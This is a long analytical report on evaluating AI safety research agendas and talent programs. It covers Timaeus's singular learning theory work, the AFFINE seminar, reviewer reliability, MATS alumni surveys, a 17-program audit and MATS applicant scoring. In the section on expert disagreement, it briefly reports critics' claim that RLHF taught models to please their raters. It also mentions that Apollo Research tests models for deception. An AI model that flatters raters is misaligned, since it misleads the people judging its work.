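By early 2025 Timaeus had published a series of papers that confirmed predictions of the theory in small networks. Versions of λ for individual parts of a network could show how its attention heads, components that pass information between words, took on different roles. The researchers also said they had scaled the methods to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". The journal version of the result on stages, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), was more cautious and called its evidence of a link between the loss geometry and development "suggestive".

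A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, with no role in Timaeus, tested the connection in November 2026 in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). They used Pythia-1B, a public language model that comes with 154 snapshots from its training. The task was to predict the closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They switched off parts of the model and watched its predictions to identify which components did the task, and found 26 out of 144. They then measured how tightly the data constrained each component and checked whether the two kinds of evidence agreed.

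In the finished model, components with a higher estimated λ tended to matter more when switched off, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. During training, changes in a related measure, the curvature of the loss, correlated with changes in a component's effect at a median of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers compared each component's curvature with the median effect across the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the entire model shared. On natural text with brackets, where they had not separately identified the responsible components, the rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

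Ji and colleagues also found a fault in the standard way of estimating λ, which makes random changes to the parameters and averages the resulting loss. At this scale, the usual settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and altered the model's predictions, so the samples no longer came from the neighborhood of the trained network. When they kept the changes small enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate, and anything more the theory might add typically came to about 0.03 percent.

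This test used one model and one artificial task, and the results for small networks still stand. The idea that a network's geometry reflects its function still holds in part. The claim that the engineering problems were solved looks premature, and other groups should try to reproduce the large-model results with a corrected estimator.

### Whether outsiders took it up

An agenda's uptake is easy to count, but the count is easily inflated. The name "developmental interpretability", for example, has spread further than Timaeus's idea. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* lists papers by several groups outside Timaeus, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) uses the agenda's name for a whole field. But the methods in that review's abstract, such as probing and circuit analysis, did not come from singular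 learning theory, and Timaeus's researchers have pointed out that people were studying networks over the course of training before Timaeus existed.

A stricter count would include only work that uses λ or the tools that grew out of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, has a section explaining the coefficient. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites the versions for individual components as one reason to study such coefficients. Neither shows that the tools work. The study by Ji and colleagues is stronger evidence of uptake, even with mixed results, because its researchers put their own effort into testing whether the tools work.

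Funders also supported the agenda. Timaeus began with $145,000 and had about $2.5 million for 2025. In June 2026 its leaders joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, which soon received a grant of up to $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs, and the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. The money supports a portfolio of approaches, so it reflects confidence in the people and the plan more than a judgment about singular learning theory.

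### Whether it bears on the hard part

For most alignment theorists, the hard part is predicting how a very capable system will behave in situations nobody could test in advance. Joar Skalse addressed this problem in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), arguing that the theory does not explain why networks generalize, that is, perform well on data they never saw. He described a model with 15 parameters that can represent polynomials up to the fourth degree, and argued that its lowest λ belongs to a more complicated polynomial than necessary. A low λ therefore need not mean a simple function, and preferring low λ need not lead to good generalization. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician behind the agenda, replied that λ measures how complex a function is to represent with a particular model's parameters, not how complex it is in the abstract. Skalse said Murfet had clarified his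 point very well. He still considered the theory overhyped, but thought it might explain sudden changes during training.

Other experts reached different verdicts. Vanessa Kosoy called developmental interpretability one of the most interesting alignment agendas, though she would have centered it on generalization instead of phase transitions. She also said the theory didn't explain how its idealized learner relates to real training or what makes neural networks special. She had a stake in the work, since she thought it might combine well with her own agenda. Vaintrob warned in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that for large networks with finite data, the theory's approximations could be wrong by enormous factors.

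John Wentworth made the strongest case for relevance in a comment on the 2023 proposal. He argued that sudden changes matter for safety because people watching a model can extrapolate gradual changes but get no warning of abrupt ones. This argument applies to fewer of the stages if many of them are slow, as Timaeus later found.

The remaining test is practical use, and there is little evidence of it so far. In early 2025 Timaeus acknowledged that confirming the theory did not show it would make AI safer, and aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements on frontier models within 6 to 12 months. In June 2026 Resolution's founders, who include Timaeus's leaders, wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. They added that singular learning theory might show developers when to intervene in training, but not what behavior to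 aim for. Developmental interpretability therefore does well on falsifiable claims and uptake, partly passes on surviving results, and has not yet passed on relevance.

### AFFINE's case against asking for output

The organizers of AFFINE, a seminar on alignment theory, think that asking newcomers for gradable work does harm. A private funder paid for thirty people to spend a month in a chateau near Prague, starting in late April 2026. The original funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, was for about 35 participants. Mentors gave talks and advice, but participants learned mostly from each other, using an app where they marked the topics they could explain.

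In their retrospective, AFFINE's organizers argue that the field has not yet found the right terms for stating the alignment problem. But funders and employers reward work they can easily evaluate, and most programs want results within months. The organizers say the only reliable way to produce results that fast is to work within somebody's existing framing. Newcomers who might have done foundational work therefore end up on sub-problems that are easier to reach but less important. The organizers expect AI to take over the well-specified problems first, which would make people who can find the right questions more valuable.

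AFFINE's organizers wanted participants to think freely, without regard to output. "We can't measure that," they wrote, but they believed they had succeeded, citing the number of whiteboards people filled. They also reported participants' average ratings, though they said the numbers didn't matter. Out of 10, participants rated their likelihood of recommending AFFINE at 9.1, its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8.

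The recommendation score can't support the argument, because people like intense months among clever colleagues whether or not anyone asks for output. MATS fellows, who had to write a plan and present results within ten weeks, gave their program 9.2 in winter 2023-24, and all five Refine participants said they would highly recommend Refine. The seminar's organizers still cited participants' "overwhelmingly positive" reaction as evidence of their own ability when they asked for money to prepare a second seminar, scheduled for January.

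The argument itself has some support. At AFFINE, participants who heard that nobody would judge their output didn't believe it, and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. They relaxed only when the organizers told them to do ambitious theory and not to expect much headway in a month. At MATS, fewer fellows came to see their publication record as an obstacle to a career over the winter of 2023-24. MATS thought this suggested that they had concentrated on publishable projects instead of changing direction repeatedly. Some MATS mentors play down output and encourage fellows to change direction often, because they think this develops better judgment.

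However, newcomers may already prefer tractable problems before any program measures them. Among 1,331 MATS applicants in 2024, interpretability drew the most interest. Freedom to choose a topic doesn't guarantee originality either. Refine assigned no topics, and two of its five participants still ended up near established approaches. Timaeus developed an unusual theoretical agenda while publishing quickly, although Murfet brought years of mathematical experience that a newcomer would lack.

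AFFINE could test its claim more directly than its organizers suggest. Participants could write a page before the seminar, and another a year later, explaining which problem they would work on and why. A program that does demand output could collect the same pages. Graders who didn't know which program or year a page came from could judge whether the writer had moved toward easier problems or more important ones. Before the seminar, AFFINE described its main purpose as giving newcomers a deep understanding of large parts of the problem. An examiner can test that understanding by asking participants to defend their views against a well-informed skeptic.

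### How far expert graders agree

All of these proposals need graders, and studies of research funding suggest that one grader is not enough. In a 1981 study, Stephen Cole and colleagues had a second set of reviewers evaluate 150 proposals submitted to the US National Science Foundation. They estimated that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on its merits and its applicant and half on chance, including which reviewers read it. In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers rated 25 cancer research applications under the procedures of the US National Institutes of Health. Different reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications.

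That result probably overstates the problem, because all 25 applications had eventually won funding. Elena Erosheva and colleagues showed in 2021 that agreement can fall to zero among strong proposals even if the same reviewers can tell strong from weak across the full range. But an evaluator who compares the agendas of a selective program's best alumni is working in the same narrow range.

In AI safety, experts even dispute whether some of the field's best-known work helped at all. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Resolution's founders call it today's primary alignment technique and cite Geoffrey Irving's early role in it as a credential. Critics reply that it made chatbots commercially useful, which brought in investment and sped up the AI race, and that it taught models to please the people rating them. In January 2023 Paul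 Christiano, who helped develop the technique, argued that its effect on the pace of AI had been modest and that researchers needed basic methods before they could study harder problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments and thought that its part in ChatGPT's success had sped up AI considerably. Both understood the technique but disagreed about what would have happened without it, which a more detailed rubric would not have resolved.

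### What a workable panel would look like

Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces noise. If a single score has reliability r, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences, the average of k independent scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.2, averaging five scores raises reliability to 0.56, and averaging ten raises it to 0.71. The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so averaging helps much less when ten reviewers share one view of the problem.

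Independent reviewers are hard to find in a small field. Kosoy, who reviewed developmental interpretability, and Kendiukhov, who surveyed it, were both mentors at AFFINE. Julia Persson, who works on QACI, helps run AFFINE. A panel should exclude anyone who mentored, funded or worked with the lead, and declare any remaining ties. It should also include at least one committed skeptic and one specialist from outside AI safety. For Timaeus, a statistician could have judged whether λ adds any information beyond curvature without having a view on alignment.

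The panel would score falsifiable claims, surviving results, uptake and relevance separately, because an average would hide a profile as uneven as Timaeus's. It would also publish the spread of reviewers' scores, since a program that wants new directions may prefer an agenda that two reviewers rate 10 and two rate 2 to one that all four rate 6. Shimi's standard of "radically different" could be a separate score, so that a sound variation on an existing approach wouldn't count as a failure. The evaluator could test the panel by mixing in agendas from several years ago, with names and dates removed, and checking whether reviewers rate those that later held up above those that didn't. Experienced reviewers would recognize some of them, so the test would work best with the outside specialists.

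Reviewers' time limits how widely a program can use such a panel. Five reviewers spending four hours on each agenda would need 1,200 hours for a cohort of 60, or about 30 weeks of a senior researcher's time. If the program waited two or three years and sent the panel only the agendas of the six or so alumni who had their own, the reviews would take about 120 hours.

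## What alumni surveys show: MATS and an audit of 17 programs

Programs that publish evidence of their effects rely mostly on alumni surveys and counts of where alumni work, because reviewing research agendas takes weeks of expert time and a survey needs only a form and some reminder emails. MATS has published more of its survey results than most programs, so readers can judge how much those results establish.

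### MATS's 2024 survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. It published the results that October. Seventy-two of about 157 alumni responded, or 46 percent.

Of the 72, 49 percent said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (control means keeping an AI system in check even if its goals are wrong). Another 29 percent said they were conducting alignment research independently. MATS combined these into its headline figure of 78 percent. One respondent was working on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). During or after the program, 68 percent had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, and 63 percent had met a research collaborator through MATS.

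The job figures are easy to misread because each is a percentage of a different group. Since MATS, 54 percent of respondents, or about 39 people, had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 percent accepted an offer, which is at most 25 people, or about a third of respondents and a sixth of the alumni MATS asked.

MATS also asked whether the program had made any outcome worse. One person thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and another said the experience had slowed their involvement in AI safety. A third said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70 percent sure that this was a good thing. A count of people working on alignment would include the third person as a success.

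### The alumni who did not answer

About 85 alumni did not answer, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 percent (56 of 157), if none of those 85 were, to 90 percent (141 of 157), if all of them were. In general, if a share r of alumni respond and a share p of respondents report an outcome, the share among all alumni lies between pr and pr + (1 − r), a range as wide as the share who did not answer. The table applies this to the survey's main figures.

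| Outcome in 2024 | Respondents (of 72) | Lowest possible share of all 157 | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alignment work | 56 | 36% | 90% |
| Job or internship in alignment or control | 35 | 22% | 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 21 | 13% | 68% |
| Published alignment research | 49 | 31% | 85% |

Neither extreme is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the overall share would be about 57 percent. The conventional margin of error is only about 7 points, but it assumes the 72 respondents were a random sample of the 157. People with good news may be more likely to answer, and people who have left the field may not open the email. But some successful alumni are too busy to reply, so the bias could in principle go the other way.

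A correction to the report offers a small clue about alumni who didn't respond. MATS had originally listed five alumni as working on capabilities, but removed two who had not completed a program in the period covered. Two of the remaining three first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics, and MATS listed them anyway for transparency. Counting them would raise the share working on capabilities from 1 in 72 to 3 in 74. Survey researchers often treat late respondents as a rough guide to people who never respond, because both groups ignored the first requests. But two people are too few to prove anything, and MATS may have mentioned them only because they worked on capabilities. The category is also loose, since one of the three described their work as boosting AI safety start-ups at an incubator.

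MATS had the same problem on a smaller scale when it followed up on its April to July 2024 extension. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 fellows. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, and three had no job, which MATS called a partial failure of its support for people leaving the program. Depending on the other 18, the share of all 36 fellows working full time on safety could have been from 31 to 81 percent, and the share without a job from 8 to 58 percent.

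Unlike the larger survey, this follow-up could compare what fellows wanted with what they got, because MATS had asked about their career plans near the end of the extension. Recording plans in advance avoids relying on people's memories of what they wanted, which can shift to fit how things turned out. Almost all had hoped to join an existing safety organization. One person had planned to co-found a safety organization and did so. MATS found no clear case of someone who aimed for a frontier lab, a company building the most capable AI models, and got there.

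One way programs can shrink the gap left by non-respondents is to make the survey hard to skip. The organizers of a 2022 summer course on machine learning safety got every graduate to answer an anonymous survey. According to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, students received their stipend only after confirming in a separate, named form that they had completed it. This only works while the program still owes people money, so it can't be used for surveys sent years later, when some alumni might have become leads. Answers to those surveys can be scarce. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* drew on a survey with 24 responses, from about 10 percent of participants. With the other 90 percent missing, the lowest and highest possible shares of participants with any given outcome are about 90 percentage points apart.

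The other way is to look people up. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, did this for the 342 participants in a course it ran in 2022. In *2022 AI alignment course impact*, its staff estimated from the application forms that 18 participants, or 5 percent, were already working on AI safety when they were accepted. They then searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs for signs of safety work by each participant, and by this count the share had risen to 37 percent. A search has no non-respondents, but it misses people who work in confidence or leave little trace online, so it tends to undercount. The searchers must also decide what counts as safety work. MATS could have looked up its 85 missing alumni in about 14 hours, at ten minutes each.

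### "Possibly" and "probably"

MATS reported that 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This is separate from the share working on alignment, which is also 78 percent. Only 68 percent of respondents had published alignment research, so the figure probably refers to those 49 or so people. That would be about 38 people, or about half of the respondents and a quarter of the alumni surveyed.

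Combining "possibly" and "probably" into one figure loses most of the information in the answers. Almost anyone can truthfully say that a paper possibly would not have happened if they had spent those months somewhere else, but "probably" is a much stronger claim. Suppose that "possibly" means a 25 percent chance and "probably" a 75 percent chance. If all 38 people chose "possibly", one would expect about 10 of them to owe their publication to MATS, compared with about 29 if they all chose "probably". The published figure is consistent with either case, or anything between them.

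Respondents could also report more than one effect. In addition to the 78 percent, 10 percent said that MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, 14 percent said one to six months, and 8 percent said that it had much improved the quality, which brings the total to 110 percent. In the section on other achievements, one person who organized two conferences said that the conferences probably would not have happened without MATS and also that MATS had sped them up. That makes sense if the person was unsure what would have happened instead. But an evaluator who separately added up the publications that MATS caused and the months it saved would count some of the same work twice. MATS could avoid this by asking each person for a percentage chance that the work would have happened anyway and, if so, how much later.

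Even with better wording, people would have to guess what would have happened without the program. Evaluators in other fields have compared participants' opinions with measured results. An article on NextBillion describes a program that taught farmers good agricultural practices. More farmers were promoters than detractors, but the evaluation, which included a randomized trial, found that the program had failed to increase their knowledge. Farmers may be worse than researchers at judging what they learned, but researchers have stronger reasons to be generous, since many MATS alumni still rely on people they met there for references, collaborators and jobs.

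The survey also suggests that many fellows were strongly committed before they arrived. Thirty percent of alumni said they would have attended without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023. People that determined might well have found their way into alignment research without MATS. But their answer also shows how much they valued the program, and a determined fellow can still fail to find a mentor. So the answer is a reason to suspect a selection effect, but it doesn't measure one.

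### How few of the figures concern leads

None of the headline figures measures how many alumni became independent research leads. A person who runs experiments for someone else's team counts toward the 78 percent working on alignment, and a co-author of a LessWrong post counts toward the 68 percent who published.

In the 29 percent "conducting alignment research independently," "independently" means without an employer, so the figure is less relevant than it looks. Some of these people were probably leads by the plain definition, with their own question and their own grant, while others were between jobs. Six of the 18 fellows in the extension follow-up were doing independent research, and MATS noted that several were continuing it while they looked for a permanent position. Earlier, most of those considering this path had worried about how unstable it was. Someone who directed a team at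 an AI company and the most junior intern would both have ticked the box for working on alignment.

Only the last question about outcomes is directly relevant to research leads. It invited alumni to describe other achievements in their own words and gave founding an alignment organization as an example. Sixteen people answered. The examples MATS published include four new organizations: Timaeus, Cadenza Labs, PRISM Eval and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. If each came from a different respondent, at least 6 percent of survey respondents, or 2.5 percent of all alumni surveyed, had co-founded an organization. The founders of Apollo and Timaeus gave quite different accounts of how much credit MATS deserves for their organizations.

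The true number of leads was probably higher. Alumni read on the form that most respondents wouldn't have anything to add, which may have discouraged those who were modest or hurried from answering. The form also had no prompt about supervising other researchers, heading a team inside a company or starting an agenda that others had taken up. Asking alumni who chose their current research question and how many people they supervise would reveal more about leadership than the report's percentages do.

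### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. An unsigned MATS analysis from 2026, part of a review of how the program selects fellows, covers the 106 respondents whose latest cohort was the fourth or later. (MATS numbers extensions separately, so 5.1 is the extension of cohort 5.0.) The author warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond and that respondents' views of what MATS did for them are subjective, so the survey should be read as evidence about the "upper-bound" of MATS's impact.

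"Upper bound" here means that the figures are probably too high. Some could still be too low, because the analysis treats blank answers as "no", so anyone who skipped the question about publications counts as unpublished.

Extension 5.1 shows how much survey respondents can differ from other participants. In the second survey, four respondents had it as their latest cohort. All four had published, received funding and joined an AI safety organization, and all four counted as being at a frontier lab. But 36 fellows took part in the extension, and at least three of them were jobless in December 2024. Some of those may have found work in the following months, and others may appear under a later cohort. Even so, a reader who had only the second survey would see only successful outcomes for this extension.

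Its employment columns are also hard to interpret. Weighted by cohort size, about 95 percent of respondents are listed at AI safety organizations and 81 percent at frontier labs, so at least three-quarters must be counted in both columns. All 18 respondents from extension 8.1 are listed as frontier lab employees, although the program they were extending had only run that summer. The frontier lab column probably includes more than permanent jobs. The range in the analysis's written summary is more believable: 50 to 80 percent or more of respondents, depending on the cohort, work at a safety nonprofit or company.

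The publication figures show the lag between a program and its results. In each cohort from 4.0 to 7.1, between 64 and 100 percent of respondents had published since MATS, compared with 40 percent in 8.0 and 33 percent in 8.1. An evaluator who compared cohorts without allowing for the lag would conclude that MATS was getting worse.

About 46 percent of the 106 respondents reported receiving funding after MATS, but extension funding probably inflates this figure, as it does the results of the grant test of independence.

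The analysis also misdescribes its own table of the ways respondents said MATS had helped them. Better research or technical skills had the most mentions, with 32, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24, a reference from a mentor with 21 and individual support from staff with 13. Yet the summary says that connections and résumés "dominate" and that people named skills less often. That is true only if résumés, connections and references are counted together, which gives 75 mentions, many of them probably from the same people. Skills also came first in the 2024 survey, where 49 percent said MATS had improved their skills and 38 percent said it had given them credentials that helped with hiring.

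This ordering matters for judging whether a program adds anything to the field. A program that mainly gives fellows a better résumé and a good reference helps them beat other candidates for jobs that someone would have filled anyway, while one that improves their skills may improve the work itself. Neither survey measured skills, so both rely on the fellows' own impressions.

MATS hasn't yet replaced the 2024 report. When critics questioned its evidence in 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS quoted that report's figures and said that an updated analysis was under way.

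### Seventeen programs audited

The criticism came from an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no ties to any of the programs. In 2026 the specialist audited the results that 17 talent programs had published, using AI to find and extract claims and then checking each figure against the program's own page. The programs included MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, the Talos Fellowship, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The specialist estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programs.

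| What the program published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome, including staff and overheads | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside the headline figure | 2 |

The missing comparison groups are the most serious gap. Athey and Palikot (2022) studied a mentoring program for women in Poland who wanted to move into technology jobs. The program had more applicants than places, so the researchers chose at random whom to admit. Within four months, 42 percent of those admitted had found a technology job, compared with 29 percent of those who were not. The program's effect was therefore 13 points, but readers who saw only the 42 percent would have credited it with more than three times that. Most AI safety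 programs select far more strictly, so selection could account for an even larger share of their alumni's success.

Every audited program that discussed what would have happened without it relied on asking participants. None had published anything on whether employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

The auditor also found that programs put their most impressive numbers in the documents with the least detail. LASR Labs, a London research program, said only in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, a European AI policy program, gave a figure of 70 percent (58 of 83 alumni) in a donation appeal. Neither had published a retrospective or an impact report. BlueDot said that 25 percent of its graduates landed "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or giving its method or the number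 of graduates. ARENA and MATS, which do publish reports, gave lower figures and explained their limits.

BlueDot's earlier analysis stated the number of participants, the share already in the field and the method. It also tried to separate people the course had added to the field from those it had sped up. According to *2022 AI alignment course*, 105 more participants were working on AI safety after the course than before, but 85 of them had already been interested in such careers, and the course had sped them up. That left 20 whom it had probably brought into the field, or about 6 percent of the 342. The split is the organizers' own judgment, but it shows how a claim of 37 percent can shrink to 6 percent once they consider what would have happened anyway. The newer 25 percent figure can't be broken down this way.

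A lack of time or money doesn't explain all the gaps. Future Academy, a fellowship outside the audit with a core staff of about two, published its total cost, including salaries, of $229,726, or about $11,000 per fellow. It also discussed a control group and warned that its conclusions could easily change within six months. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 programs to pay for an outside assessment and publish it in full, including the least favorable estimate.

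The auditor concluded that the best-funded programs tended to share the least data. MATS disputed this, pointing out that it had the most money of the group and shared a lot of data. It also suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned the audit because the camp was struggling to raise money. MATS is also one of the two programs that gave a response rate, so it is an important exception to the pattern. With only 17 programs, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

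The audit covered only what programs had made public. Some programs may have unpublished comparison groups, and funders have evaluated some programs without releasing the results. But applicants, donors and outside researchers can't use evidence that isn't published. As an inexpensive remedy, the auditor suggested using records the programs already hold to compare the careers of fellows and narrowly rejected applicants.

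### What MATS and ML4Good replied

Kidd replied that the main goal of MATS is to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, "not to be entirely counterfactual" for getting them hired, so it chooses the strongest applicants it can find. He reasoned that these applicants would take a better option if they had one, because a full-time job at a leading safety organization pays more and carries more prestige than a fellowship.

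The argument shows that most fellows probably had no better offer on the day they accepted, but they might have had one a few months later. Kidd's reply is consistent with this, because MATS says it aims to speed people up. A program with that aim should report how many months it saves people, but the 2024 survey measures this only partially, and only for publications. Most respondents who addressed the question chose the vaguer claim that the publication might not have happened at all. The auditor pointed out that the time until someone's first job in the field is observable, so MATS could compare it between fellows and similar people who did not attend.

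MATS said in the same discussion that its most valuable results, including new organizations and people in leading roles, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. Refine's experience suggests they can take longer, since one of its two founders began leading an organization only after at least two and a half years.

Another commenter raised a benefit the audit had left out. When a program picks strong people, employers can rely on its judgment and spend less on screening applicants. Part of the selection effect is then a real service to the field, even if no fellow learns anything. The auditor agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person without the program.

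ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, responded by publishing an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment reported more than most of the 17 programs did, including the response rate of its alumni survey, an attempt to estimate outcomes for people who did not answer, the full cost per outcome, and caveats next to the headline figure. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before sending the survey, so it could not pick whichever answers looked best. But it chose them after its cohorts began, so it may already have known how some alumni were doing. It had no comparison group but said it aimed to have one for its next cohort.

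ML4Good also asks applicants to commit to completing the surveys after the bootcamp. This takes little effort and should raise the response rate, though the promise isn't a formal contract.

ML4Good already had the assessment when the audit appeared, and the public criticism only led to outsiders being able to read it. Other programs may have similar unpublished documents.

### A checklist for alumni claims

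A reader can test any claim about a program's alumni with these questions.

- What exactly did the program count? "Working on AI safety" could mean a permanent job, a short contract, a doctorate or unpaid research, and "gone on to work" could mean a job that the person has since left.
- Could someone meet the description while following another person's research direction? If so, the figure doesn't count leads.
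- How many people were eligible, how many did the program ask, and how many answered? The reported share multiplied by the response rate is the lowest possible share among everyone asked.
- How long after the program did the alumni answer?
- How many of them were already working in the field when they started?
- What happened to similar people who did not attend?
- If alumni judged the program's effect, what did the question say, and how many people chose each answer?
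- Did the program choose its measure before it knew the results, and can an outsider check them?

LASR Labs says that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but this doesn't measure how many became research leads, because an engineer on someone else's project would count. The figure may also include people who have since left the field or who work in security jobs with little connection to AI safety. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so 90 percent of one cohort would be 11 to 14 people. It has published no report supporting the figure, so readers can't check how many alumni it covers, how LASR Labs learned what they were doing, or how many had worked in the field before. If the figure came from a survey that half the alumni answered, the true share could be as low as 45 percent. LASR Labs could settle much of this by giving the number of alumni in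 each type of job and the date when it checked, as Talos partly did with its 58 out of 83.

MATS's claim about how many of its alumni become founders is easier to check. When it advertised its Autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS described its work as training the next generation of AI safety "researchers and founders", and it opened a new track for founding and field-building. It counts 10 percent of its alumni as co-founders of active AI safety start-ups, which would be at least 63 people if the base is the more than 630 researchers it says it has accelerated. An outsider could check them against public records without a survey. The claim doesn't show how many of them set a research direction or would have founded something anyway. With a list of the organizations and their founding dates, an evaluator could start on the second question by checking which founders already had a team or a plan before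 they applied to MATS.

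## Predicting leaders early: selection scores, mentor ratings and first impressions

An evaluator has to wait to count leads, because alumni take 6 to 18 months to become them by Kidd's estimate, and one of Refine's two founders took longer. MATS scheduled cohorts for summer 2026, autumn 2026 and January 2027, so it will choose several more groups before it learns what the first one produced. Programs therefore want something they can observe early that predicts later leadership.

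A program could use an early indicator of leadership to choose applicants, and an evaluator could use one to judge the program before any leads appear. For the second use, the indicator must also be something the program can improve, and improving it must make later leadership more likely. Suppose that people who apply with three published papers often become leads. The program would have a reason to admit more of them, but its teaching can't change how many papers they had when they applied, so an evaluator can't use that number to tell whether the teaching works.

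### How MATS scores applicants

The most detailed public evidence comes from 31 unsigned analyses that MATS (2026) generated in May from its own records to help choose its autumn fellows. One covers the 2025 alumni survey. The others draw on five cohorts of applications, along with mentors' ratings, research plans and a list of alumni publications. MATS did not correct for the number of comparisons, and about five in every 100 comparisons with no real relationship would pass the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. MATS mainly guarded against this by trusting results that recurred across cohorts.

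About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. They described their background and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. For the rest, a language model scored their materials against rubrics. On the empirical track, MATS combined the scores into a composite:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

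The technical execution score is 50 percent machine learning engineering, 30 percent software engineering and 20 percent mathematics. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was adjacent to the work they had applied for, and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with adjacent experience, a research score of 3, technical scores of 3, 2 and 4, and a soft-skills score of 2 would get 0.50 × 2.55 + 0.35 × 2.9 + 0.15 × 2, or 2.59 on a scale from 0 to 4.

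The 600 or so applicants with the highest composite scores could then apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors. The streams ranked their own applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers. The composite formula has no separate term for independence.

### Predicting who gets in

MATS tested whether the composite predicted which applicants at least one stream would rank, and reported the result as an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher composite than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

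MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 empirical applicants but 0.68 among the 791 who reached the streams. The higher figure is partly circular because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the streams, and no stream ranked the applicants MATS held back. The lower figure comes from a group whose scores vary less, which usually makes a predictor look weaker than it is (range restriction).

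The restriction is more severe for anything that happens after admission, since mentors rate only the people who got in. Suppose a score correlates with performance at ρ among all applicants, and the scores of those admitted spread only u times as widely as everyone's. The correlation among those admitted is then about

r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²).

If a selection score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among applicants, and the standard deviation of scores among fellows is 0.4 times that among applicants, the correlation among fellows would be about 0.22. The score would then appear to account for only 5 percent of the variance in performance among fellows, compared with 25 percent among applicants.

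In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, scores on a standard programming test predicted admission in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But among admitted fellows, the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. The rank correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, with 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

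Selection could produce this pattern even if coding ability matters. If a program admits anyone whose coding and knowledge of AI safety add up to enough, fellows who code badly must know a lot about safety, so the two abilities will correlate negatively among fellows even if they are unrelated among applicants. The results partly fit this account. Coding scores correlated with mentors' ratings of safety knowledge at −0.18 in cohort 7.0 and −0.33 in cohort 8.0, but at 0.05 in cohort 9.0. The data support only the conclusion that, among people who pass the rest of the selection process, better coders do not get better ratings. They can't show what would happen if MATS admitted people who code worse than any past fellow.

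MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the composite with an outside measure, a five-hour engineering test set by a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. Among the 87 applicants who completed the test in 2026, the correlation was 0.05, with a 95 percent interval from −0.17 to 0.26. These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction applies here too. And the test measures engineering skill, which a research lead may or may not have.

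### Predicting mentors' ratings

Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission, and MATS averages the four scores. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports how much of the variation in these averages application features explained. This share, R², is 0 if the features predict ratings no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 if they predict every rating exactly. The features explained 8 percent of the variation in cohort 7.0, 34 percent in cohort 8.0 and 26 percent in cohort 9.0. MATS summarized these results as less than 25 percent, although two of the three are higher.

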